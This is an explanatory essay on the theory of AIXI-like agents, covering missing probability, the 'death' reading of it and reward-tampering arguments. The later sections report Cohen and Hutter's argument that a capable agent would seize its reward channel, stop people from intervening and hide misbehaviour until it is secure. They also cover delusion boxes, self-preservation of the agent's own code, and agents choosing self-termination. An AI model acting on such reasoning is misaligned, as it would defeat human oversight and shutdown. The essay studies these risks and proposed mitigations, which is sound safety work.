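The proof shows that AIQI's reward predictions become accurate for every action, including those it considers bad, because it occasionally takes each action at random. AIQI otherwise chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, so it could gain little by changing any single action. Kim and Lee then add up these small possible gains over the steps within the effective horizon to limit how much AIQI could gain by changing its whole policy.

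With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, an agent satisfies the conditions if it predicts the total reward of the next 149 steps and acts at random once in 2,000 steps. The class of predictors must also contain the true distribution of AIQI's future rewards, which depends on AIQI's own behaviour. Reflective oracles can provide such a class. If several interacting AIQI agents meet this condition, they approach a Nash equilibrium to within ε.

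The same technique repairs an earlier result about Self-AIXI, a 2023 agent that learns models of itself and its environment. The original proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee consider unjustified. They replace these assumptions with a fixed rate of random actions.

AIQI is not self-optimising when it has to learn from a history that another policy produced. Suppose that policy either stays outside a room, for a total reward of 0.6, or enters and presses one of two buttons at random. One button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The average reward for entering was 0.5, so AIQI predicts 0.5 for it and stays outside. AIXI would learn from the same history which button gives 1, and enter. Kim and Lee prove that such failures can persist even where a self-optimising policy exists. In that case, Hutter's theorem guarantees that the Bayesian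 agent for the class of environments is self-optimising.

AIQI's guarantee also doesn't bound how long learning takes. In environment ν above, an agent that acts at random once in 2,000 steps chooses down at random with probability 1/4,000 per step. If it had to rely on these random actions to go down six times in a row, it would need about $4 \times 10^{21}$ steps, roughly a trillion lifetimes of $2^{32}$ steps.

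## Environments that may stop before the lifetime ends

The examples so far assume that the agent receives a percept, and with it a reward, at each of its m steps. AIXI's mixture ξ does not guarantee this. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* gives the reason: some programs print part of a sequence and then halt, or run on forever without printing anything more. After any history, the probabilities that ξ assigns to the possible next percepts therefore add up to less than 1. For an environment ν, the missing probability at step k is

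$$L_\nu(h_{<k}\, a_k) = 1 - \sum_{e_k} \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}\, a_k).$$

Suppose three programs fit the history, with lengths of 10, 11 and 11 bits. One of the 11-bit programs halts after the agent's next action. The other two have 3/4 of the weight, so the missing probability is 1/4.

A semimeasure is a probability assignment whose total may fall short in this way, and a measure is one without a shortfall. Hutter notes in his 2007 chapter that ξ is strictly speaking only a semimeasure, but considers this acceptable or correctable. In the simpler case of prediction without actions, *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) points out that some probability is missing after every string, not just unusual ones.

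### Two forms of the objective

Missing probability is what separates the iterative and recursive definitions of value, which the discussion of computability compared. For a policy that supplies the actions, the iterative definition, which is AIXI's original formula, gives

$$\sum_{e_{1:m}} (r_1 + \dots + r_m)\; \nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}).$$

The recursion, written out, gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{e_{1:k}} r_k\; \nu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}).$$

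For a measure, the original formula and the recursion are equal, because the probabilities of all continuations of $e_{1:k}$ to step m add up to the probability of $e_{1:k}$. For a semimeasure, they may add up to less. The original formula then weights $r_k$ by the probability that percepts keep arriving until step m, while the recursion weights it by the probability that they arrive until step k.

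In an example with a lifetime of two steps, action A gives a reward of 1, and then the environment stops with probability 1/2. Action B gives a reward of 0.6, and the environment continues. The reward at step 2 is 0 in any case.

| | Original formula | Recursion |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1 + 0) · 1/2 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| B | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| Choice | B | A |

The agent would certainly receive the reward of 1, so A has the higher expected total. The original formula halves that reward because of something that happens after the agent has received it.

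The same thing happens when the environments are written as programs. Suppose two programs of equal length fit the history and differ only in that one halts after A. The original formula counts a program only in futures where it prints all m percepts, so it counts both programs in the future that begins with B but only one in the future that begins with A. If each program has weight w, B scores 1.2w and A scores 1.0w.

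Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the agent can lose almost all the reward it could have obtained. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward ε and lets the environment continue forever without further reward. The original formula assigns the first action a value of 0, so an agent using the formula chooses the second. They describe this as conditioning on surviving forever. The word "conditioning" can mislead, because the formula doesn't divide by the probability of survival. If it did, A would be worth 1 in the two-step example and the agent would choose it.

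Over a long lifetime, even a small risk of stopping can make a large difference between the results of the two formulas. Suppose that working earns a reward of 1 per step but carries a 1% chance after each step that the environment stops, while resting earns 0.01 per step without risk. With m = 1,000, the recursion gives about 100 for always working and 10 for always resting. The original formula gives about 0.04 for always working and 10 for always resting.

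The original formula also undermines the argument for leaving past rewards out of the calculation. Let m be 3, and suppose the agent receives 10 at step 1 and nothing at step 3. At step 2 it can take a reward of 1, after which the environment stops with probability 0.2, or a reward of 0.6 with no risk of stopping. At step 1, the agent compares (10 + 1) · 0.8 = 8.8 with 10.6 and plans to take the safe action. At step 2, the formula no longer includes the 10, so the agent compares 0.8 with 0.6 and takes the risky action instead. A fixed lifetime therefore keeps plans consistent under the original formula only if the environment cannot stop. Under the recursion, the risky action has the higher value by 0.4 at both steps.

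Hutter's chapter presents the recursion and the single sum as the same model, and extends the equivalence of his formulations to every semimeasure, including ξ. The examples show that this extension fails for the recursion and the single sum. Leike and Hutter explain that the single sum was adapted from the search methods of game-playing programs, where it causes no trouble because games don't lose probability. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adopts the recursion and treats the original formula as the historical definition. But according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt still gives a definition that leaves out the rewards of histories that end early.

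The recursion expresses AIXI's stated aim better, since it gives the expected sum of the rewards the agent actually receives. It still does not determine what missing probability means.

### Filling the gap

One way to remove the gap is Ray Solomonoff's normalisation, which divides the probabilities of the next symbols by their total at every step so that they add up to 1. If ξ assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to two possible percepts, they become 2/3 and 1/3. The two forms of the objective then agree again.

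Normalisation has two drawbacks. A program can approximate ξ from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it cannot approximate the normalised version this way. Normalisation is also not unique. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes an alternative that first removes every program whose output is finite and then rescales the rest by a constant. Suppose there are only two programs, with equal weights. One prints a single 0 and halts, and the other prints 1s forever. Solomonoff's method gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the first symbol, because both programs print a first symbol. The alternative removes the program that halts, so it gives all the probability to 1.

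*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* regards Solomonoff's version as the most attractive, philosophically and technically. However, it has a further drawback for an agent that acts, because the agent would treat an action as if it could not stop the environment, even when it probably would. If 99.9% of the weight lies on programs that halt after some action, normalisation discards them and uses the remaining 0.1% to predict what follows.

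*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) mentions another repair for what it calls the semi-measure problem. This repair keeps the probabilities unchanged but adds finite sequences to the set of outcomes. The missing probability after a history becomes the probability that the sequence ends there, so the probabilities add up to 1.

In these terms, both forms of AIXI's objective are ordinary expected utilities. They differ in the utility they assign to a history that stops early. The recursion assigns it the total reward received before it stopped, and the original formula assigns it 0.

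### Missing probability as death

In their paper on universal priors, Leike and Hutter remark that when no percept arrives, one can say either that the environment has ended or that the agent has died. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) develop the second description in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they define death at step k as the absence of the percept $e_k$. A policy chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so without $e_k$ the agent takes no further actions. The definition is general, because any assignment of death probabilities to histories can be represented by some semimeasure.

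They then show that the same agent could be facing an environment that never stops. This new environment adds a special percept with a reward of 0, which has exactly the missing probability and repeats forever once it has occurred. The new environment is a measure, and every policy has the same value in it as the recursion gives in the old one. An agent that plans with a semimeasure therefore behaves as if it would receive a reward of 0 at every remaining step after death, although its definition doesn't specify that reward.

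With nonnegative rewards, 0 is the worst possible outcome. Martin and colleagues prove that, in this case, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain death if some other action has a positive value. They do not claim that it avoids every risk. In the two-step example, an agent that uses the recursion accepts a 50% chance that the environment will stop, because it has nothing left to gain at step 2.

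With negative rewards, 0 is the best possible outcome, and AIμ chooses certain death whenever it can. Suppose five steps remain, and the agent can either take −0.2 and end the environment or receive −0.1 at every step. Ending gives a total of −0.2 and continuing gives −0.5, so the agent ends it. If we add 1 to every reward, ending gives 0.8 and continuing gives 5 · 0.9 = 4.5, so the agent continues.

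Adding a constant to every reward can now change the choice, because the constant is added once in the shorter life and five times in the longer one. Any constant above 0.075 reverses the choice. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the choice, because it leaves 0 unchanged.

The reversal happens because the implicit reward for death does not shift with the other rewards. A designer can fix this by including the special percept explicitly and raising its reward from 0 to 1 as well. Ending then gives 0.8 + 4 · 1 = 4.8, which still beats 4.5. Hutter's assumption that rewards are nonnegative therefore loses no generality for an environment that always continues, but for ξ it amounts to deciding that stopping is never better than going on.

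Martin and colleagues suggest using this dependence by giving an agent negative rewards, so that it might destroy itself once it is capable enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. The designer would not have to write a rule that the agent might learn to evade. The researchers concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a significant design challenge. AIXI would also have to infer which actions stop its percepts without ever having observed them stop, whereas AIμ knows which actions do this.

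### What survival teaches

The same lack of observations affects AIXI's estimate of its risks. Suppose the agent dies with probability 0.1 at each step in a risky environment, while a safe environment produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops. Each percept is then 0.9 times as probable in the risky environment as in the safe one. If the agent starts with equal belief in both, it gives the risky one a probability of about 0.5% after surviving 50 steps. No percept could raise that probability, because the only evidence for the risk would be the agent's own death.

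Martin and colleagues prove that this holds for AIXI in computable environments generally. As long as percepts keep arriving, the missing probability that ξ assigns along the actual history goes to zero, whatever the true risk, so AIXI comes to predict as if the environment were otherwise identical but had no risk of stopping.

This can lose the agent reward. Suppose that after those 50 steps the agent has 10 left. It can go on as before and get 1 per step, or move to a place it knows is safe and get 0.7 per step. It expects about 9.98 from going on and 7 from moving, so it goes on. If the risky environment is the true one, the expected reward from going on is only about 5.9, so AIμ would move.

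The inference is sound given the agent's starting beliefs. If half of such agents started in the safe twin, about 99.5% of those still running after 50 steps would be in it. The few agents that survive the risky environment by luck bear the loss, and they cannot tell that they are exceptions.

AIXI's confidence applies only to actions it has tried. In another example from the paper, one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, and it learns nothing about jumping from the safe action, so it can go on believing that jumping would kill it.

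### Missing probability as ignorance

Under the death reading, a program that stops producing output describes a world that ends. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter propose that the world continues and the program has only stopped predicting it. The missing probability then belongs to continuations about which the program gives no information.

A semimeasure then represents a set of probability measures, which specialists in imprecise probability call a credal set. Each measure keeps all the probability that ν assigns and distributes the missing part among the continuations of the history where it went missing. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that two steps remain. The first reward is certain to be 1. At the second step, ν assigns probability 1/2 to a reward of 1 and leaves the other 1/2 unassigned. The expected total is 1.5 if the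 unassigned half goes to a reward of 0, and 2 if it goes to a reward of 1. The credal set contains both cases and everything between them. Solomonoff's normalisation selects the case with a total of 2, since 1 is the only reward to which ν assigns probability at the second step.

Wyeth and Hutter use a rule that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For nonnegative totals G, the Choquet integral is

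$$\int_0^\infty \nu(G \ge b)\, db.$$

The Choquet integral is computed by taking the probability ν guarantees for a total reward of at least b, and integrating it over all levels b. In the example, this probability is 1 for b up to 1 and 1/2 for b between 1 and 2, so the integral is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. This is the lowest expected total in the credal set, and the two are always equal for the semimeasures in the paper if totals are bounded. An agent that maximises the Choquet integral therefore chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected total.

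The recursion also gives 1 + 1/2 · 1 = 1.5. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values agree whenever the possible rewards are nonnegative and include 0, because the worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 at every remaining step, as death does. So in AIXI's standard setting, an agent that expects to die behaves the same as one that plans for the worst continuation.

The recursion and the ignorance reading give different values when the lowest possible reward isn't 0. In what Wyeth and Hutter call the perilous environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but half the time produces no percept. The reward at step $k$ has weight $2^{-k}$. Under the recursion, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3. Under the ignorance reading, rewards continue after the percepts stop, and each is at least 1 because that is the lowest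 possible reward. Counting each of them as 1 raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3, which makes action 2 the better choice.

It also removes the dependence on the reward scale. In the five-step example, let −0.2 be the lowest possible reward, which becomes 0.8 after the shift:

| Method | End or continue, original rewards | End or continue, after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 0 or −0.5: end | 0 or 4.5: continue |
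| Recursion | −0.2 or −0.5: end | 0.8 or 4.5: continue |
| Choquet integral | −1.0 or −0.5: continue | 4.0 or 4.5: continue |

Every measure in the credal set describes a life of full length, so adding 1 to every reward raises every expected total by 5 and does not change the choice. The lowest possible reward does matter, because a designer who lists −10 as a possible reward makes silence look far worse, even if the environment never gives that reward.

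The death reading fits best when the true environment can stop. If no further percepts or rewards will come, the recursion correctly counts only the rewards the agent has already received. The death reading also lets a designer assign any utility to a finite history, such as a penalty for stopping early. Wyeth and Hutter note that Choquet integrals cannot express all such utilities.

The death interpretation is harder to defend as an account of ξ. ξ has missing probability because some programs stop producing percepts, and they can stop when nothing threatens the agent. Because round numbers have short descriptions, ξ gives more weight to stopping after 1,000,000 steps than after most nearby numbers, which makes little sense as a forecast of death. Conversely, a program can represent the destruction of the agent's hardware as an endless run of blank percepts, with no probability missing.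 In the forum post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth says he does not think the death interpretation has been sufficiently justified.

The ignorance reading explains the gap better, but it does not explain why the agent should assume the worst. Wyeth and Hutter admit this and suggest looking for a well-founded normalisation instead. The Choquet integral applies the worst case only to the missing probability, so it can still rank policies by the rest, whereas a worst-case rule over AIXI's whole class of environments gives every policy the same score. A program can also approximate the Choquet value from below if the utility is nonnegative, continuous and can itself be approximated from below by a program. The recursion generally loses this property once rewards can be negative. The property is convenient for proofs, but it is not evidence about what happens after a program stops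 producing output.

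## When the source of the reward is also unknown

AIXI knows which part of each percept is the reward, but not what produces it. In any real machine, some physical process has to deliver the reward to the agent as a number. AIXI's formula contains only that number, not what the designer wants it to measure.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that this gap would lead a sufficiently capable agent to take control of the process that delivers its reward. According to the reference page *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

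### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in an article for The Decoder. A magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The box is never wrong, so the example sets aside the difficulty of measuring what people want. Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience:

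- Box hypothesis: the reward equals the number on the box.
- Camera hypothesis: the reward equals the number the camera sees.

While the camera has a clear view of the box, both hypotheses predict every reward correctly, so experience never changes their relative weights.

The two hypotheses predict different rewards only when the number on the box differs from the number the camera sees. The agent then receives the number the camera sees, which refutes the box hypothesis. No result can refute the camera hypothesis, because whatever number arrives is the reward. Cohen and colleagues say that the agent can therefore never separate the message from what it refers to. It may conclude that people were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that.

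Under the camera hypothesis, the best policy is to control what the camera sees for the rest of the agent's lifetime, which would require preventing people from intervening. Taking control only briefly would be a poor choice because the objective is total reward. With 1,000 steps left, a single reward of 1 followed by shutdown gives a total of 1, while ordinary work at 0.8 per step gives 800.

The agent would also never have enough security. Suppose $10^9$ steps remain and it can cut its risk of losing all that reward from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$. Doing so raises its expected total reward by about 900, and the formula subtracts nothing for the energy the agent uses. Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and win.

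Ignorance of the reward's source only delays this. AIμ knows the environment that generates its percepts, including any way to alter the signal, so it wouldn't need a test. An agent certain of the box hypothesis behaves well only because it holds a false belief and never checks it.

### Whether the agent considers both hypotheses

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through six assumptions behind the conclusion. One is that a very capable agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. AIXI meets this assumption by definition, because its hypothesis class contains every computable environment.

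Another assumption is that the agent doesn't start out with an overwhelming preference for the hypothesis its designer intended. Cohen accepts that this can fail. For a chess program, "winning is rewarded" is far simpler than a hypothesis in which a computer on Earth evaluates the games and might be interfered with, so the program would spend no time on the second hypothesis. But an agent that does varied work in the world needs a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds few bits.

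A designer could try to teach the agent the difference by showing the camera false numbers and pressing a button that marks them as invalid. The camera hypothesis would still fit the data if it said that the reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Each exception makes the hypothesis longer, so enough of them might make its weight negligible. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether this could work. For AIXI, the answer also depends on the reference machine U, so a designer can't assume the natural-looking hypothesis is shorter.

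### Whether a test is worth its cost

Cohen also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and that experimenting sacrifices little reward. AIXI satisfies the first assumption by definition, but how much reward it sacrifices by experimenting depends on the environment.

As with any trial, a test is worthwhile only if enough steps remain to use the result. Suppose that ordinary work yields a reward of 0.8 per step, control of the signal would yield 1, and a test takes one step and yields nothing. If the camera hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 and gaining control takes no further steps, ten remaining steps are enough. If its probability is 0.01, the agent needs 402. With a long enough lifetime, testing can be worthwhile even if the prior considerably favors the intended hypothesis.

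As with other irreversible trials, the benefit of testing can't outweigh a high risk of permanent loss. Here, the risk is that people notice the test and switch the agent off for good. If the camera hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, the agent accepts at most an 11% risk of shutdown, however long it has left. Cohen replies that a brilliant agent can usually devise an experiment with little expected loss. That is plausible, but the assumption then depends on how closely people watch the agent and how much of this the agent can foresee.

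### Whether the agent can control the signal

The remaining assumptions are that some available course of action would give the agent lasting control, and that a much more capable agent would beat people in a contest for that control. Unlimited computation lets AIXI find any such plan that its model of the world contains, but doesn't guarantee that one exists. Cohen thinks a sufficiently rich set of actions probably includes one. Nothing in the theory of AIXI supports this claim, which is about the world and the agent's interface.

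The interviewers object that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and that other AI systems could guard against an AI's attempt. Cohen answers that guards which also maximise reward would accept an arrangement that gave them all maximum reward. His answer doesn't cover guards with other objectives.

Cohen also doubts that weaker agents would cause a smaller version of the same disaster. If people can still switch the agent off, misbehaving is a bad way to maximise long-term reward. The kind of agent he describes would therefore behave well until it could keep control, so a record of good behaviour is weak evidence that it will continue.

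### Delusion and survival

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) give four AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets the agent replace its inputs with any others, and ask which agents would use it. They skip the question of how an agent might gain such control.

| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Yes |
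| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal defined by its observations | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Number of inputs it predicts correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Knowledge of its environment | Not consistently |

Ring and Orseau support most of these answers with informal arguments. For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be its probability that the delusion box exists and $\bar r$ its expected reward per step without using it. Trying the device is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even if the agent would receive the maximum reward in a world without a delusion box. The agent therefore uses the device at the latest when

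$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

For $\bar r = 0.8$, that is a probability of about 0.83. The goal-seeking agent may need a much lower probability. The value of reaching its goal halves with each step of delay, so if reaching the goal takes ten steps in the world and three with the delusion box, a probability above 1/128 is enough.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the device because inputs it programmed itself teach it nothing about the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the most suitable design for general intelligence. Its drawback is that people can't direct it, since it seeks knowledge whether or not they need that knowledge.

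Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. In their special case, the code is either intact or replaced by a simple program that always receives a reward of 0. An intact agent with a delusion box can receive 1 at every step, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The argument applies to an agent that knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving similarly. With a fixed lifetime, the agent's interest in survival would end at step m.

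### AIXI and trained systems

AIXI maximises its reward input by definition, so *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* treats "reward hijacking" as the eventual outcome for AIXI. In a trained system, by contrast, rewards are used to adjust the parameters, and the resulting system may pursue something other than reward.

Alex Turner makes this objection in the post *Reward is not the optimization target*. The interviewers on Hear This Idea illustrate it with a breeder who always picks the dog that does a task best. After many generations, the dogs may be excellent at the task without knowing about the selection. Evolution likewise selected people for reproductive success, and many don't care about it.

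Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must work out what counts as success in each game, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation, whatever the observation is called. He also thinks evolution is a poor comparison because it is slow and acts only on real lives, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can correct a system's behaviour in situations that haven't happened yet.

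This reply is strongest for agents that continue to receive feedback while they work. It shows that they need evidence about their goal, but leaves open whether training would make them value the evidence itself or what it stands for. It is also unclear how far the theory applies to current models. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question to what degree models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning internally make decisions the way AIXI does.

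### Utilities over histories

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which cites the 2022 argument, replaces the reward channel with utility functions over histories. But the goal-seeking agent had no reward channel either, and it still used the delusion box because its utility depended on its observations. Wyeth and Hutter's utilities can also depend on actions, so a designer could in principle give a low utility to every history that involves interference. The designer would have to recognise interference from the history alone, even though an action's effects depend on the unknown environment.

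Bill Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions, which score the state of the world in the agent's model instead of the agent's inputs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but adds that agents with bad models have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die drying their hair. The proposal is also difficult to apply to AIXI, because AIXI's model is a mixture of programs with no shared way of representing the world. The utility function would have to locate the same object, such as the box, in all of them.

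The agent may also be unable to learn about a quantity that never reaches its inputs. Suppose going left has a hidden value of 1 in one environment and 0 in another, the values for going right are reversed, and both environments always produce the same percepts. If the agent gives the environments equal weight, each action has an expected value of 0.5 at every step. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes that replacing the hidden reward with its expected value preserves expected utility but changes regret. In this example, AIμ gets 1 per step, but the replacement would give it 0.5.

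A specified utility can also be the wrong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that human preferences are too complex to write down, and that pursuing any fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once an agent is capable enough. The paper says most known cases of reward hacking are harmless, so its claim concerns more advanced systems. If the argument is right, protecting the objective from interference solves only part of the problem.

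### Learning what to value

An agent could instead treat rewards or human behaviour as evidence about what people want. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward process, meaning that tampering would serve its existing objective. An agent that treats the reward only as evidence gains nothing by tampering with it. Suppose people's utility function is $u_1$ or $u_2$ with equal probability. An untampered signal could reveal which it is, but a number the agent set itself would be the same in both cases, so the probabilities would stay at 1/2.

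The designer then has to supply initial probabilities for the possible utility functions and an account of how the signals relate to them. If that account is wrong, the signals may not reveal the error.

Inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a goal from people's actions, has a similar weakness. Cohen points out that people might have taken the recorded actions to pursue their goals in life, or to put human-looking actions into the machine's records. He grants that an agent may find the second explanation less plausible from the start than the camera hypothesis.

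### Counting reward only within an episode

A designer can also leave the reward as it is and shorten the period over which it counts. Suppose the agent in the example above already accepts the camera hypothesis, and gaining control takes k of its n remaining steps, during which it receives no reward. Gaining control is worthwhile only if $n - k > 0.8n$, or $n > 5k$. In an episode of 100 steps, gaining control must therefore take fewer than 20 steps to be worthwhile, while in a lifetime of $2^{32}$ steps it could take about 859 million.

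The agent can still learn from all its earlier episodes, because what it remembers and which rewards it counts are separate choices. It has less reason to test where its reward comes from, because any reward it loses by testing must be made up within the same episode. But if it finds out by accident, it knows the answer in every later episode.

Cohen warns that the end of the episode must also be secure. If an agent that counts one hour of reward could stop the clock after an hour and a half, its effective horizon might be much longer than an hour. In AIXI's formula, no action can change m, but a physical machine needs some device to keep count.

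Cohen therefore suggests combining short episodes with isolation. The agent and the person who rewards it share a sealed enclosure, only rewards given before the person leaves count, and the episode ends early if information might leak out. The agent might still flatter or mislead that person to get reward. Cohen considers this bad but not disastrous, because the agent gains nothing from what the person does afterwards. The drawbacks are that the agent can be useful only through what that one person understands, and that it has no reason to start work that produces results only in a later episode.

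Other designs weaken the maximisation itself. Cohen and Hutter studied a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the lowest reward any of its more plausible models predicts, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. Over time the agent does at least as well as its mentor, but it may turn down unfamiliar plans that would have been better.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which imitates people but chooses only from the best-scoring share of what they might do. If that share is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as in the imitation. If the share is one in a trillion, the quantiliser could be certain to take an action that the imitation gives a one-in-a-million chance merely because it can't rule the action out. Cohen prefers an imitator that leaves such probability unassigned and asks for another demonstration.
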